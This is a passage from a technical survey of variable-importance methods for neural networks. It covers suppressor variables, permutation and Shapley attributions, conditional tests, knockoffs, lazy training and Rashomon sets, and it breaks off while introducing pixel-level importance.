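Suppose a blood marker rises with the severity of a disease, $Y$, and also with the patient's natural baseline, $N$. Severity and baseline are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. A laboratory measures the marker, $X_1 = Y + N$, and separately measures the baseline, $X_2 = N$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the severity exactly, so the perfect model is

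$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$$

A ReLU network can compute this with two hidden units, as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

The baseline is a suppressor variable. It has no marginal association with the outcome, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable. The best prediction from $X_2$ alone is the average severity. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1/2$, which explains half of the variance, and the two variables together predict the outcome without error.

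| Measure | $X_1$ (marker) | $X_2$ (baseline) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Marginal $R^2$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refitting | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permutation | 4 | 2 |
| Shapley share | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Removing $X_1$ raises the loss from 0 to 1, and removing $X_2$ raises it to 0.5. Permuting a variable produces an error equal to the difference between two independent draws of that variable, which has variance 4 for the marker and 2 for the baseline. In the Shapley calculation, $X_2$ does not reduce the loss if it is added first, but reduces it by 0.5 if it is added second.

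Only marginal $R^2$ gives the baseline zero importance. The gradient ranks it equal to the marker, and a change of units could rank it higher. If the laboratory recorded $N/10$ instead of $N$, the baseline's coefficient would be −10, but the baseline alone would still carry no information about severity.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) suggests that suppressors are common in real data. Its example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading. According to *Feature salience* (2026), a watermark that overlaps an object in an image could also be a suppressor, because a classifier can subtract it from the object.

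### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want a nonzero score to be evidence that an input and the outcome are related. They call this the statistical association property:

$$\text{nonzero score for } X_j \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

A method that meets the requirement must give zero to the baseline, but it may also give zero to an input that is associated with the outcome.

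Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores of common methods for a similar problem, in which the target is −1 or 1. The first input is the target plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, the second is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have correlation $c$. The best linear model has the weights

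$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c \, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. If $c$ isn't zero, the second input gets credit from all of these methods:

- The gradient is $w_2$.
- SHAP with marginal filling gives $w_2 x_2$. So does LRP's basic rule, since it is the same as gradient times input.
- SHAP with conditional filling gives a score that depends on the values of both inputs.
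- Permutation importance is $2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$, because shuffling the second input brings back the noise that it had been canceling.

The paper's printed formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear model. The correct score is the weight times the difference between the input and its baseline. This is also generally nonzero, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

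For a patient with a marker of 3 and a baseline of 1, the perfect model gives a severity of 2. With zeros as the reference input, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and LRP's basic rule all attribute 3 to the marker and −1 to the baseline. LRP's positive-only rule attributes 2 to the marker and the desired 0 to the baseline, but only because the baseline's contribution is negative, regardless of its association with severity. If the baseline is −1 instead, its contribution is positive, and the same rule attributes 3 to the marker and 1 to the baseline.

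The methods that reliably give the suppressor zero in this problem relate each input to the output separately. One is the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is 1 for the marker and 0 for the baseline. Wilming and colleagues also approve of a version of the Shapley share that keeps the full model's weights for every subset of inputs. This version gives the suppressor zero only because the weights stay fixed, and when Wilming and colleagues refit the model for each subset, the suppressor gets a nonzero share, as in the table above.

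Wilming, Budding and colleagues found the same problem in experiments for *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023). They trained linear classifiers on artificial images in which they knew which pixels carried the signal, and most of the methods they tested couldn't separate those pixels from suppressors. They also give a medical example in which a marker's normal level differs between the sexes but the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to correct the marker, and a doctor who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the disease.

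### How much this rules out

Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods without the property can't reliably support scientific discovery, model checking, or decisions about what to change in the real world. They argue that such methods can mislead discovery because a high score may belong to a variable that has nothing to do with the disease. They can also mislead model checking, since a doctor who knows that the baseline is unrelated to severity might reject a perfect model for relying on it.

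Their most useful point is that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, doesn't establish that a model's predictions differ by that attribute. In the blood example, the output equals $Y$, which is independent of the baseline, even though the formula contains the baseline. Deleting $X_2$ to make the model fairer would leave $(Y + N)/2$ as the best prediction, which does depend on the baseline. Of two equally sick patients, the one whose baseline is 1 higher would get a prediction 0.5 higher.

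This conclusion is too strong for some kinds of checking. Suppose the instrument that measures the baseline fails and records zero for everyone. The model's loss rises from 0 to 1, and the gradient of −1 correctly shows that an error in this input changes the output by the same amount in the opposite direction. An engineer who wants to know which recorded values the network responds to needs this input to have a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs is asking a different question from a doctor, and that no single explanation can answer both.

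The property also causes trouble for discovery itself. One of their examples of discovery is a disease that depends on an interaction between unknown genetic factors. If the interaction is like the earlier one between two coins, where the outcome depends only on whether they differ, then each factor is independent of the disease. A method with the property must give both of them zero, although together they determine who gets sick. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that looking at one variable at a time isn't enough, and illustrate this with an outcome that is the product of two variables. (Their example works if the variables are −1 or 1. With 0 and 1, as printed, each variable does have a marginal association with the outcome.)

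### Two incompatible standards

Under the minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, a variable scores zero only if it is independent of the outcome given the others. Once we know that the marker is 3, the severity is $3 - X_2$, so the baseline determines it completely. The axiom therefore requires a score above zero for the baseline, while the statistical association property requires exactly zero, so no measure can satisfy both, however much data we have.

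The baseline's marginal association with severity is nil and its conditional dependence is as strong as it could be. Either can be the right thing to measure:

- The marginal standard suits someone who will have only one variable, such as a clinic choosing a single screening test. It also suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements differ between sick and healthy people.
- The conditional standard suits someone deciding whether a measurement is worth having in addition to the others. A hospital that stopped measuring the baseline because its marginal $R^2$ is zero would lose half of the explained variance.

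Neither standard identifies causes. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their model, 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. Glucose starts at 85, diabetes adds 40, each unit of carbohydrate adds 0.4, and there is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. For a patient whose glucose is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate, 21% after 60 units and less than 0.1% after 100 units.

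Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative score. A big breakfast is an alternative explanation for the high glucose reading, so knowing about it lowers the predicted probability of diabetes. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and knowing its value makes those causes dependent on each other. The conditional score is a correct guide to prediction, but reading it as dietary advice would be badly wrong, because it doesn't mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

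### Inputs that never occur

The permutation losses of 4 and 2 are correct because the formula $x_1 - x_2$ is right for every pair of values. A trained network isn't guaranteed to be, because training constrains it only where there are data, and shuffling one of two correlated variables produces combinations of values that the data don't cover.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Permuting the pregnancy values tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, mention patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure, and people who finished high school before they were born. Impossible inputs also arise when an attribution method replaces some inputs and keeps others. If one input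 is the product of two others, almost any such replacement makes that equation false.

The toy network shows how this affects the scores. In this example, the population has two members, (1, 1) and (3, 3), with true outcomes 4 and 12. The network $f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ predicts both exactly, and so does $g(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1$. Swapping the members' values of one variable creates the inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1), which no member of the population has. On these inputs, $f$ outputs 8 and 7, while $g$ outputs 4 and 12.

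| Rise in squared loss after swapping | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network $f$ | 12.5 | 20.5 |
| Model $g$ | 64 | 0 |

By this measure, $x_2$ is the more important variable in $f$ and has no importance in $g$, although the two models give the same output for every case in the population. The scores correctly describe the two formulas, but the formulas differ only on inputs that don't occur in the population.

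Hooker and Mentch tested how this affects fitted models. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, with equal weights on the first five. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked those five about equally for a linear model, a random forest and a network with 20 hidden units. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forest and the network ranked those two above the other three, and often above an input whose true weight was 20% larger. The rankings for the linear model were still correct, because the true relationship was linear and the model therefore stayed accurate outside the data it was fitted to.

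For networks, the explanation seems to be instability. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data in which only one of two correlated inputs mattered. Predictions differed between networks far more at unusual combinations of the two inputs than near the data, and this instability makes an input look important when someone permutes it.

A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Slack and others on models that discriminate against real people. These models behave differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates, so the resulting explanations make them look fair.

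### Replacing a value with a plausible one

The obvious remedy is conditional perturbation, which draws the replacement from the variable's distribution given the other variables. To replace the blood marker, we add fresh standard Gaussian noise to the patient's baseline. To replace the baseline, we draw from a distribution with mean $X_1/2$ and variance 0.5. The loss rises by 2 for the blood marker and by 1 for the baseline, half as much as under ordinary permutation.

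In practice someone has to estimate those conditional distributions. A common method predicts the variable from the others, shuffles the prediction errors between people, and adds them back. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still produce impossible values. With two strongly correlated variables that range from 0 to 1, some of the new points fall outside the range. Their version has more steps:

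1. Replace each variable's values by the values of a standard Gaussian with the same ranks.
2. Predict one transformed variable from the others, and shuffle the prediction errors.
3. Add the shuffled errors back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values can't leave the observed range, because the last step only returns values of the right rank. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the real ones if the variables depend on one another in the way correlated Gaussian variables do. This condition fails, for example, when one variable is symmetric around zero and another is its square.

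The other drawback of conditional perturbation is that, like refitting, it distorts scores when inputs are correlated. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, both methods lowered the scores of the two correlated inputs. In the two-member population, where each variable is a copy of the other, conditional perturbation gives both variables a score of zero in both models. This removes the disagreement between $f$ and $g$, but a reader might think that neither variable matters.

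### Credit for variables the model ignores

If a model ignores a variable, replacing that variable alone never changes the output, wherever the replacement comes from. But Shapley values require us to fill in several absent inputs at once. If we draw those inputs from their distribution conditional on the known values, a variable the model ignores can still get credit for carrying information about inputs the model uses.

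Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a mistake. In their example, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. At (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional filling attributes 0.25 to each input, even though the model ignores $x_2$. Marginal filling attributes 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

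Janzing and colleagues defend marginal filling by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers typed into the program. The typed numbers cause the output, however the real characteristics affect one another. If we set one number by hand, the others keep their usual distribution, since typing a different age doesn't change anyone's blood pressure. Marginal filling computes exactly the average output after such an intervention. Lundberg and Lee had presented it as a convenient approximation to conditional filling, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right quantity to compute.

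This is a convincing account of the program, but as the comparison of $f$ and $g$ showed, a program's response to numbers typed into it can depend on behavior that no training example constrained.

Mase and colleagues defend giving credit to variables that a model doesn't use when the purpose is to study fairness. The COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending doesn't have race among its inputs, so marginal filling would give race zero credit for every defendant. They instead use cohort Shapley, which needs only real cases. It starts with the average prediction for everybody, then narrows the group to people who resemble the defendant in one variable after another, and credits each variable with the change in the average. Among 5,278 defendants in Florida, it credited race with raising the predicted risk of every Black defendant and lowering that of every White defendant.

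That result shows that predictions are associated with race, which a regulator may need to know first, but it doesn't show how the association arises. Mase and colleagues cite other researchers who found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" and don't take either side. Conditional filling avoids impossible inputs, but it needs a separate model of how the inputs are related, and adding a redundant variable changes its scores. For the patient with a marker of 3 and a baseline of 1, the average prediction is 0 if we know neither value, 1.5 if we know only the marker, and 0 if we know only the baseline. Conditional filling therefore gives the marker 1.75 and the baseline 0.25. If the data contain a second copy of the baseline, the marker gets 1.83 and each copy gets 0.08. A developer could make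 a sensitive variable look less important by including a close substitute for it.

The score of 0.25 is also positive, whereas marginal filling gave −1. Both signs make sense. This patient's baseline of 1 lowers the predicted severity compared with an average baseline of 0, but raises it compared with 1.5, the baseline we expect given a marker of 3.

Some researchers try to escape the choice by using knowledge of causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) computes what the average prediction would be if we set the known variables to their values in the real world, where a change in the baseline also changes the marker. Martin and Haufe measure how much an observed variable tells us about the outcome when we set the other variables by intervention. Setting the glucose level by hand breaks its link with breakfast, so carbohydrate gets no credit. For the blood patient, the options give these scores:

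| Version of the Shapley value | Marker | Baseline | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal filling | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional filling | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| *Causal Shapley Values* | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Martin and Haufe | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |

Only Martin and Haufe's version gives the suppressor a score of zero, but its scores add up to 0.25 less than the predicted severity of 2. The missing 0.25 is the baseline's contribution from correcting the marker. Both causal versions also require someone to specify which variables affect which others. This is easy for a marker and a baseline, but few doctors would be confident doing it for the 33 measurements in the Danish sepsis network.

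## Estimating and testing variable importance with deep networks

To test whether a variable helps predict an outcome, an analyst doesn't need to know which variables affect which. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to refute, is that the variable adds nothing once all the others are known:

$$H_0: X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$$

Many tests check a slightly weaker claim, that the best predictor does equally well without the variable. Under squared error, such a test misses a variable that affects only the spread of the outcome. The two claims are equivalent for a yes-or-no outcome, because the probability of "yes" determines the whole distribution.

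A false positive is an irrelevant variable that the test identifies as important, and analysts usually accept a 5% chance of one per test. Power is the chance of detecting a variable that matters. When testing thousands of variables, analysts often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the variables they select.

### Refitting on split data

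The most direct test is to train one network with $X_j$ and one without it, as in refitting. The analyst subtracts the first network's loss from the second's on each held-out case, then divides the average difference by its standard error. If the ratio is above 1.645, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

This cutoff assumes that the average difference is normally distributed around the true importance. Williamson and colleagues proved that this holds for large samples if, among other conditions, the typical error in the model's predictions shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. This fairly slow rate is enough because the loss rises with the square of the error near the best predictor. With 10,000 observations, for example, a prediction error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the squared loss, about the size of the sampling noise.

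The test can fail when the variable is irrelevant, which is the only case where a false positive is possible. The two best predictors are then identical, so in the limit every difference is zero and so is the standard error. The ratio compares one small training error with another, and a false-positive rate of 5% is not guaranteed. Williamson and colleagues avoid this by measuring the two losses on separate test cases. In their 2022 tests for networks, Dai, Shen and Pan do the same in one version and add random noise to the differences in another.

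Evaluating the two networks on separate test cases reduces the power of the test. Suppose each network's loss has a standard deviation of 1 across cases, but the difference between their losses on the same case has a standard deviation of only 0.2, because both networks have high losses on the same cases. If both are evaluated on the same 1,000 cases, the standard error of the average difference is 0.006. If the cases are split so that each network gets 500, the standard error is 0.063, ten times as large.

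### Replacing the variable with plausible copies

Other tests need only one trained network. In the conditional randomization test, which Candès, Fan, Janson and Lv proposed in 2018, the analyst repeatedly applies conditional perturbation to $X_j$ and computes the network's loss on each altered copy of the test data. If the variable is irrelevant, its real values are one more draw from its distribution given the other variables. With 19 copies, the real data then have a 1 in 20 chance of giving the lowest loss, so rejecting the null hypothesis when they do gives a test at the 5% level. A conditional permutation test shuffles the observed values between cases instead of drawing new ones, and favors shuffles that fit each case's other variables.

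In the blood example, the perfect model has a lower loss on the real data than on any copy with a new baseline, so the test detects this suppressor variable.

The test controls the false-positive rate with any network trained on other data. A bad network only makes the test less likely to detect a relevant variable. However, the analyst needs to know the distribution of each variable given the others, and an error in that distribution can produce false positives.

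Knockoffs extend the idea to many variables at once. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable, made without looking at the outcome. Swapping any variable with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs and copies unchanged. For example, if $X_0$ and $X_1$ have a correlation of 0.6, the copy of $X_0$ must have a correlation of 0.6 with $X_1$, but its correlation with $X_0$ can be as low as 0.2.

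DeepPINK, which Lu, Fan, Lv and Noble published in 2018, trains a network on the variables and their knockoffs together. The first layer joins each variable and its copy in one unit with two weights, so that they compete. The importance of each is its own weight multiplied by the weights along the later routes to the output, much as in Olden and Jackson's measure. Squaring the two and subtracting the copy's from the variable's gives a score $W_j$. For an irrelevant variable, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the false discovery rate below $q$, the analyst selects the variables above the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

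$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

If ten variables score above $t$ and one scores below $-t$, the ratio is 2/10, or 20%. Connection weights are a poor measure of importance, but here that only reduces power, because the comparison with the knockoffs is fair whatever the measure. Near-duplicate variables also reduce power. If two variables have a correlation of 0.99, each knockoff has to be almost identical to its original, so the network gains little by giving the original more weight.

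### Lazy training

Refitting a network for each of 33 measurements is affordable, but refitting it for thousands of variables often isn't. Lazy training replaces each refit with a small correction to the network that has already learned from all the variables. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, developed a version for yes-or-no outcomes:

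1. Train a network with parameters $\theta$ on all the variables.
2. Replace $X_j$ with its average in every case, which removes its information.
3. Treat the network as a linear function of small changes $\Delta$ to its parameters: $f(x; \theta + \Delta) \approx f(x; \theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta) \cdot \Delta$.
4. Find the $\Delta$ that best predicts the outcome from the altered data, with a penalty on large changes. This is an ordinary logistic regression with one best solution.
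5. Add $\Delta$ to the real network's parameters, compute its held-out loss, and test the increase in loss as in refitting.

The correction in step 4 matters when inputs are correlated. In the earlier example, the outcome equals $X_0$, and $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $X_0$. A linear model fitted by squared error has weights of 1 and 0. Replacing $X_0$ with its average of zero makes every prediction zero and raises the loss from 0 to 1. The correction then changes the second weight from 0 to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 0.64, the same loss as refitting the model without $X_0$. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the correction is exact here because the model is linear in its weights.

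Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 5,000 cases and ten variables, of which nine affected the outcome. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units. They compared it with logistic regression and with Dai, Shen and Pan's software:

| | Lazy training | Logistic regression | Dai, Shen and Pan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positives, linear effects | 5.9% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
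| False positives, nonlinear effects | 4.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Power, linear effects | 100% | 100% | 74–98% |
| Power, nonlinear effects | 96–100% | 3–100% | 2–85% |
| Hours of computing, linear effects | 6.0 | not given | 23.1 |
| Hours of computing, nonlinear effects | 9.4 | not given | 46.3 |

Logistic regression missed three variables whose effects were symmetric around zero, such as a squared term, because a straight line can't represent them. This is a good reason to use a network. But the ten variables were independent, so the experiment provides little evidence about correlated inputs, which are the reason for conditional tests.

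The theory doesn't explain the good results either. It requires the number of parameters to grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}/\log n$, which is about 8 for 5,000 cases, and this network had about 3,000 parameters. No single sample size can violate a condition about growth, but this network is far from the situation the proof describes. The formula for the test's variance also gives zero when the variable is irrelevant, for the reason given above, and the paper doesn't discuss this.

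On a second task, telling handwritten 8s from 9s, refitting gave the bottom half of the image an importance of 0.075. Lazy training gave 0.129, and filling in the average without correction gave 1.050. The final lazy fit took under five seconds, while a refit took 11 to 25 seconds. But choosing the penalty took 30 further fits, so the whole procedure was probably slower than refitting on this small problem.

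Singh and colleagues tested 15,837 genes for a link with cognitive impairment in 521 people. The ten most significant genes from lazy training did not overlap with the ten from logistic regression. Each test adjusted for age, sex, education and one known risk gene, but not for the other genes, so a gene could score well just by being correlated with one that matters. Even if no gene mattered, about 790 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

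### Relative centrality

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution over possible answers instead of a yes-or-no test. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues (2020) use this approach to compute a measure of variable importance called RATE (relative centrality). Their network has fixed weights in its hidden layers and a probability distribution over the weights into the output. Each draw from that distribution gives a set of predictions, and a variable's effect is its covariance with those predictions. RATE measures how much the distribution of the other variables' effects would change if this variable's effect were known to be zero, rescaled so that the values for all variables add up to 1.

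For two variables whose effects have means of 2 and 1, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the approximate formula in the paper gives 0.67 and 0.17, so the shares are 80% and 20%. If the effects were uncorrelated, both numbers would be zero, whatever their means. The paper claims that RATE still identifies an important variable whose effect is uncorrelated with the others, but its formula contradicts this.

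RATE doesn't test the null hypothesis above. In the blood example, the baseline has zero covariance with a perfect network's predictions, so its average effect and approximate score are both zero. RATE also doesn't come with an error rate, so users have to choose their own cutoff. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues judged it by how well it ranked 100 simulated variables, 30 of which had real effects. It did about as well as a method that trains boosted decision trees to imitate the network, in roughly a hundredth of the time. The computation RATE needs grows with the fourth power of the number of variables, so the current version is limited to about 10,000 variables.

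In the version of that simulation with a yes-or-no outcome and only 3,000 cases, every method tested had a 53% chance of ranking a random relevant variable above a random irrelevant one, barely better than a coin toss. The network hadn't learned to predict the outcome, so the methods had almost nothing to analyze.

### A test built into the network

The weights of an ordinary network are unsuitable for significance tests because many different weight settings compute the same function. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) avoids this problem by adding an interpretable first layer. The resulting network, DeepIn, computes $g(BX)$, where $B$ is a square matrix and $g$ is a deep network. Each row of $B$ defines a weighted combination of the variables, and column $j$ contains the weights on variable $j$. Training penalizes the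 size of whole rows and columns, so many become exactly zero. If column $j$ is zero, the network can't depend on variable $j$.

After training, they test whether each remaining column is really zero. They remove most of the ambiguity by scaling every row to length 1 and fixing its sign. They then standardize the column's entries, add up their squares, and compare the sum with the chi-squared distribution it would follow if the true column were zero. The proof assumes a smooth target function, strong enough effects, and a selection step that finds exactly the right variables and combinations as the data grow.

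In a simulation with 200 moderately correlated variables (0.2), DeepIn kept 96% of the relevant variables and 6% of the irrelevant ones. Three other variable-selection networks kept between 20% and 47% of the irrelevant ones. Among the variables that DeepIn kept, the test had power close to 100% and a false-positive rate near 5% for most of the irrelevant ones. A separate test for whole combinations of variables had a false-positive rate of 3.1%. With 4,000 cases, it detected the eight strongest of ten combinations more than 90% of the time, but the two weakest only about 10% of the time.

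The results on real data are harder to trust. Tan and colleagues predicted cognitive test scores for 295 people from 192 genes and reported p-values for the 64 genes that repeated runs consistently selected. Of these, 14 had p-values above 0.05, including three with a p-value of 1. The theory requires the number of combinations times the number of variables to be small compared with the number of people. On this data set, DeepIn kept about 138 combinations and 139 variables on average, a product of about 19,000, which is more than 60 times the number of people.

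| Method | Networks to train for $d$ variables | What the error control depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refitting | $d + 1$ | both networks come close to the best predictors; separate test cases or added noise |
| Conditional randomization | 1 | correct distribution of each variable given the others |
| Knockoffs (DeepPINK) | 1, with $2d$ inputs | correct joint distribution of the variables |
| Lazy training | 1, plus $d$ corrections | as for refitting, plus an accurate linear approximation |
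| RATE | 1 | no error control |
| DeepIn | 1, plus runs to tune the penalties | selection finds the right variables |

### Random seeds and unfinished training

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Two networks trained on the same variables with different seeds therefore have slightly different losses. This difference can make a variable appear important in the refitting test.

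Suppose a variable is irrelevant, but the network trained without it happens to have a loss 0.005 higher. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across cases, then with 1,000 test cases it is 0.8 standard errors from zero, which isn't significant. With 100,000 test cases it is 7.9 standard errors from zero. More test data makes it more likely that the analyst will wrongly conclude the variable matters, because the test correctly detects a difference between these two particular networks. Training several networks with different seeds for each set of variables and averaging their losses reduces the problem. Singh and colleagues report conflicting results for the top half of the digit images, with a p-value below 0.001 in one paragraph and about 0.39 in the next. Separate training runs are one possible explanation.

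Training also usually stops before it reaches the lowest possible loss, sometimes on purpose to prevent memorization. There is no reason to expect both networks to fall short by the same amount, so their errors may not cancel in the difference. A network may fail to learn an interaction, such as the one between two coins, and then neither variable seems to matter. The network with fewer inputs may also train better, which makes the estimated importance negative. The population value can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is a sign that at least one network is far from the best predictor.

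### Importance across all good models

Even without these problems, models that predict almost equally well can rely on different variables. Suppose the outcome is $X_0 + X_1$ plus noise with variance 1, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.99. Three linear models have these losses and permutation importances:

| Model | Loss | $X_0$ | $X_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X_0 + X_1$ | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
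| $2X_0$ | 1.02 | 7.96 | 0 |
| $2X_1$ | 1.02 | 0 | 7.96 |

A 2% difference in loss is easy to miss in a small test set, so an analyst could end up with any of the three. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, therefore look at every model whose loss is within a chosen percentage of the best model's, which they call the Rashomon set. Each model is a point whose coordinates are the importances of its variables, and the points form a cloud. In this example the cloud slopes downward because models that rely more on $X_0$ rely less on $X_1$. The analyst can see from the slope that the two variables can replace each other, which isn't visible in any single row of the table.

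The cloud of importance values across good models depends on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a data set of 124 cases 500 times and found all the good decision trees for each resample. The number of good trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that a good model can do without it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that every good model relies on it. Donnelly and colleagues propose combining the resamples into one distribution of importance for each variable, weighting every resample equally.

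At the time, small decision trees were the only nonlinear model class for which anyone could list all the good models. An analyst can train a few dozen deep networks with different seeds and settings, but a variable's importance may vary much less among them than among all good networks.

### Why one ranking can't fit every model

A ranking of correlated variables has to give something up, according to a theorem by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, who verified it with the proof checker Lean. They consider three properties:

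- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one variable above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever model the training produces.
- It is complete if it puts one variable above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.)

The theorem assumes that for some pair of variables, one model gives the first a higher importance and another model gives the second a higher importance. Then no ranking has all three properties. The proof uses the pair $X_0$ and $X_1$:

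1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts one variable first, say $X_0$.
2. Because it is stable, it puts $X_0$ first for every model.
3. But some model, such as $2X_1$ in the table above, gives $X_1$ the higher importance. To be faithful to that model, the ranking would have to put $X_1$ first, which is a contradiction.

The proof is almost immediate given two such models. Caraker and colleagues show that they exist when the variables are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the inputs and the outcome unchanged. If a network gives the two variables different importances, exchanging the weights attached to them produces a second network with the same expected loss and the importances switched.

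Correlation alone doesn't make accurate models disagree about which variable is more important. In the bystander example, the bystander has the higher permutation importance only in linear models that leave at least 31% of the variance unexplained. $X_0$ ranks first in every accurate linear model, so one ranking can be faithful to all of them. The paper's summary claim that ranking a collinear pair "reduces to a coin flip" is true of interchangeable variables but not of correlated variables in general.

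Their remedy is to give up completeness. They train many models with different seeds, average each variable's importance over the models, and report a tie when the difference between two averages is less than 1.96 standard errors. The number of models needed for a 5% chance of getting a pair in the wrong order is roughly

$$M = 2.71 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference from one model to the next. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer data set, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, which gives 120 models.

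In simulated data where variables within a group had a correlation of 0.9, retraining a single model reversed the importance order of 18.7% of within-group pairs. Averaging over 25 models cut this to 3.7%. Most of the experiments behind the paper's figures use boosted trees, and the size of the effect in networks depends on the architecture.

The ties are essential to the remedy because the averages for two interchangeable variables will still differ slightly by chance with any finite number of models, and another batch of models could reverse their order. Averaging over seeds also doesn't remove the chance effects of using a single data set. Removing those would require resampling the data, as Donnelly and colleagues do.

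The theorem is about importance to individual models. The population value of refitting importance doesn't depend on any particular model, and it is the same for interchangeable variables, so none of them ranks above another.

### When the result describes the data

A network can estimate that population value only if it comes close to the best predictor. In the bystander example, suppose that training on both variables gets stuck at $0.6X_1$, with a loss of 0.64. A second network, trained without $X_0$, also reaches 0.64, so the estimated importance of $X_0$ is zero. A third, trained without $X_1$, learns the perfect predictor, with a loss of 0, so the estimated importance of $X_1$ is −0.64. The estimates correctly measure the differences in loss between the trained networks, but the true population values are 0.64 for $X_0$ and 0 for $X_1$.

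Conditional randomization and knockoffs would still control false positives here, given the right distribution of the inputs, but they would be unlikely to detect $X_0$ with a network that doesn't use it.

The best predictor is unknown, so we can't directly check how close a network is to it. Comparing the network's held-out loss with that of other kinds of model is a partial check, since a network with clearly higher loss than boosted trees isn't close. When two networks are both close, their predictions agree on nearly every case in the population, even if their weights are completely different. Refitting then gives about the same importance with either network, so the result is a property of the data.

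## Images and text, where an input position is not a fixed variable

Every measure of variable importance for a population requires the $j$th input to mean the same thing in each case. Permutation gives one patient another patient's value of $X_j$, and refitting without $X_j$ removes it from every patient's record. Both make sense for systolic blood pressure, which is the same property in every patient. But pixel (40, 60) may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, and the seventh word may be "fever" in one medical note and "the" in another.

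We can still compute the importance of pixel (40, 60), because its brightness is a well-defined random variable, but the result isn't the importance of anything in the pictures. In some images, a position comes closer to having a fixed meaning. If researchers align brain scans to a common template, for instance, each position roughly corresponds to a part of the brain.

### Averaging scores by position

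The problem appears even in images made of a single row of five pixels. Each image contains one spot, which is white (+1) or black (−1) with equal probability, and the other four pixels are gray (0). The spot appears at the five positions, from left to right, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The outcome is 1 for a white spot and −1 for a black one. The network predicts the outcome by adding up the pixels, so it is always right.

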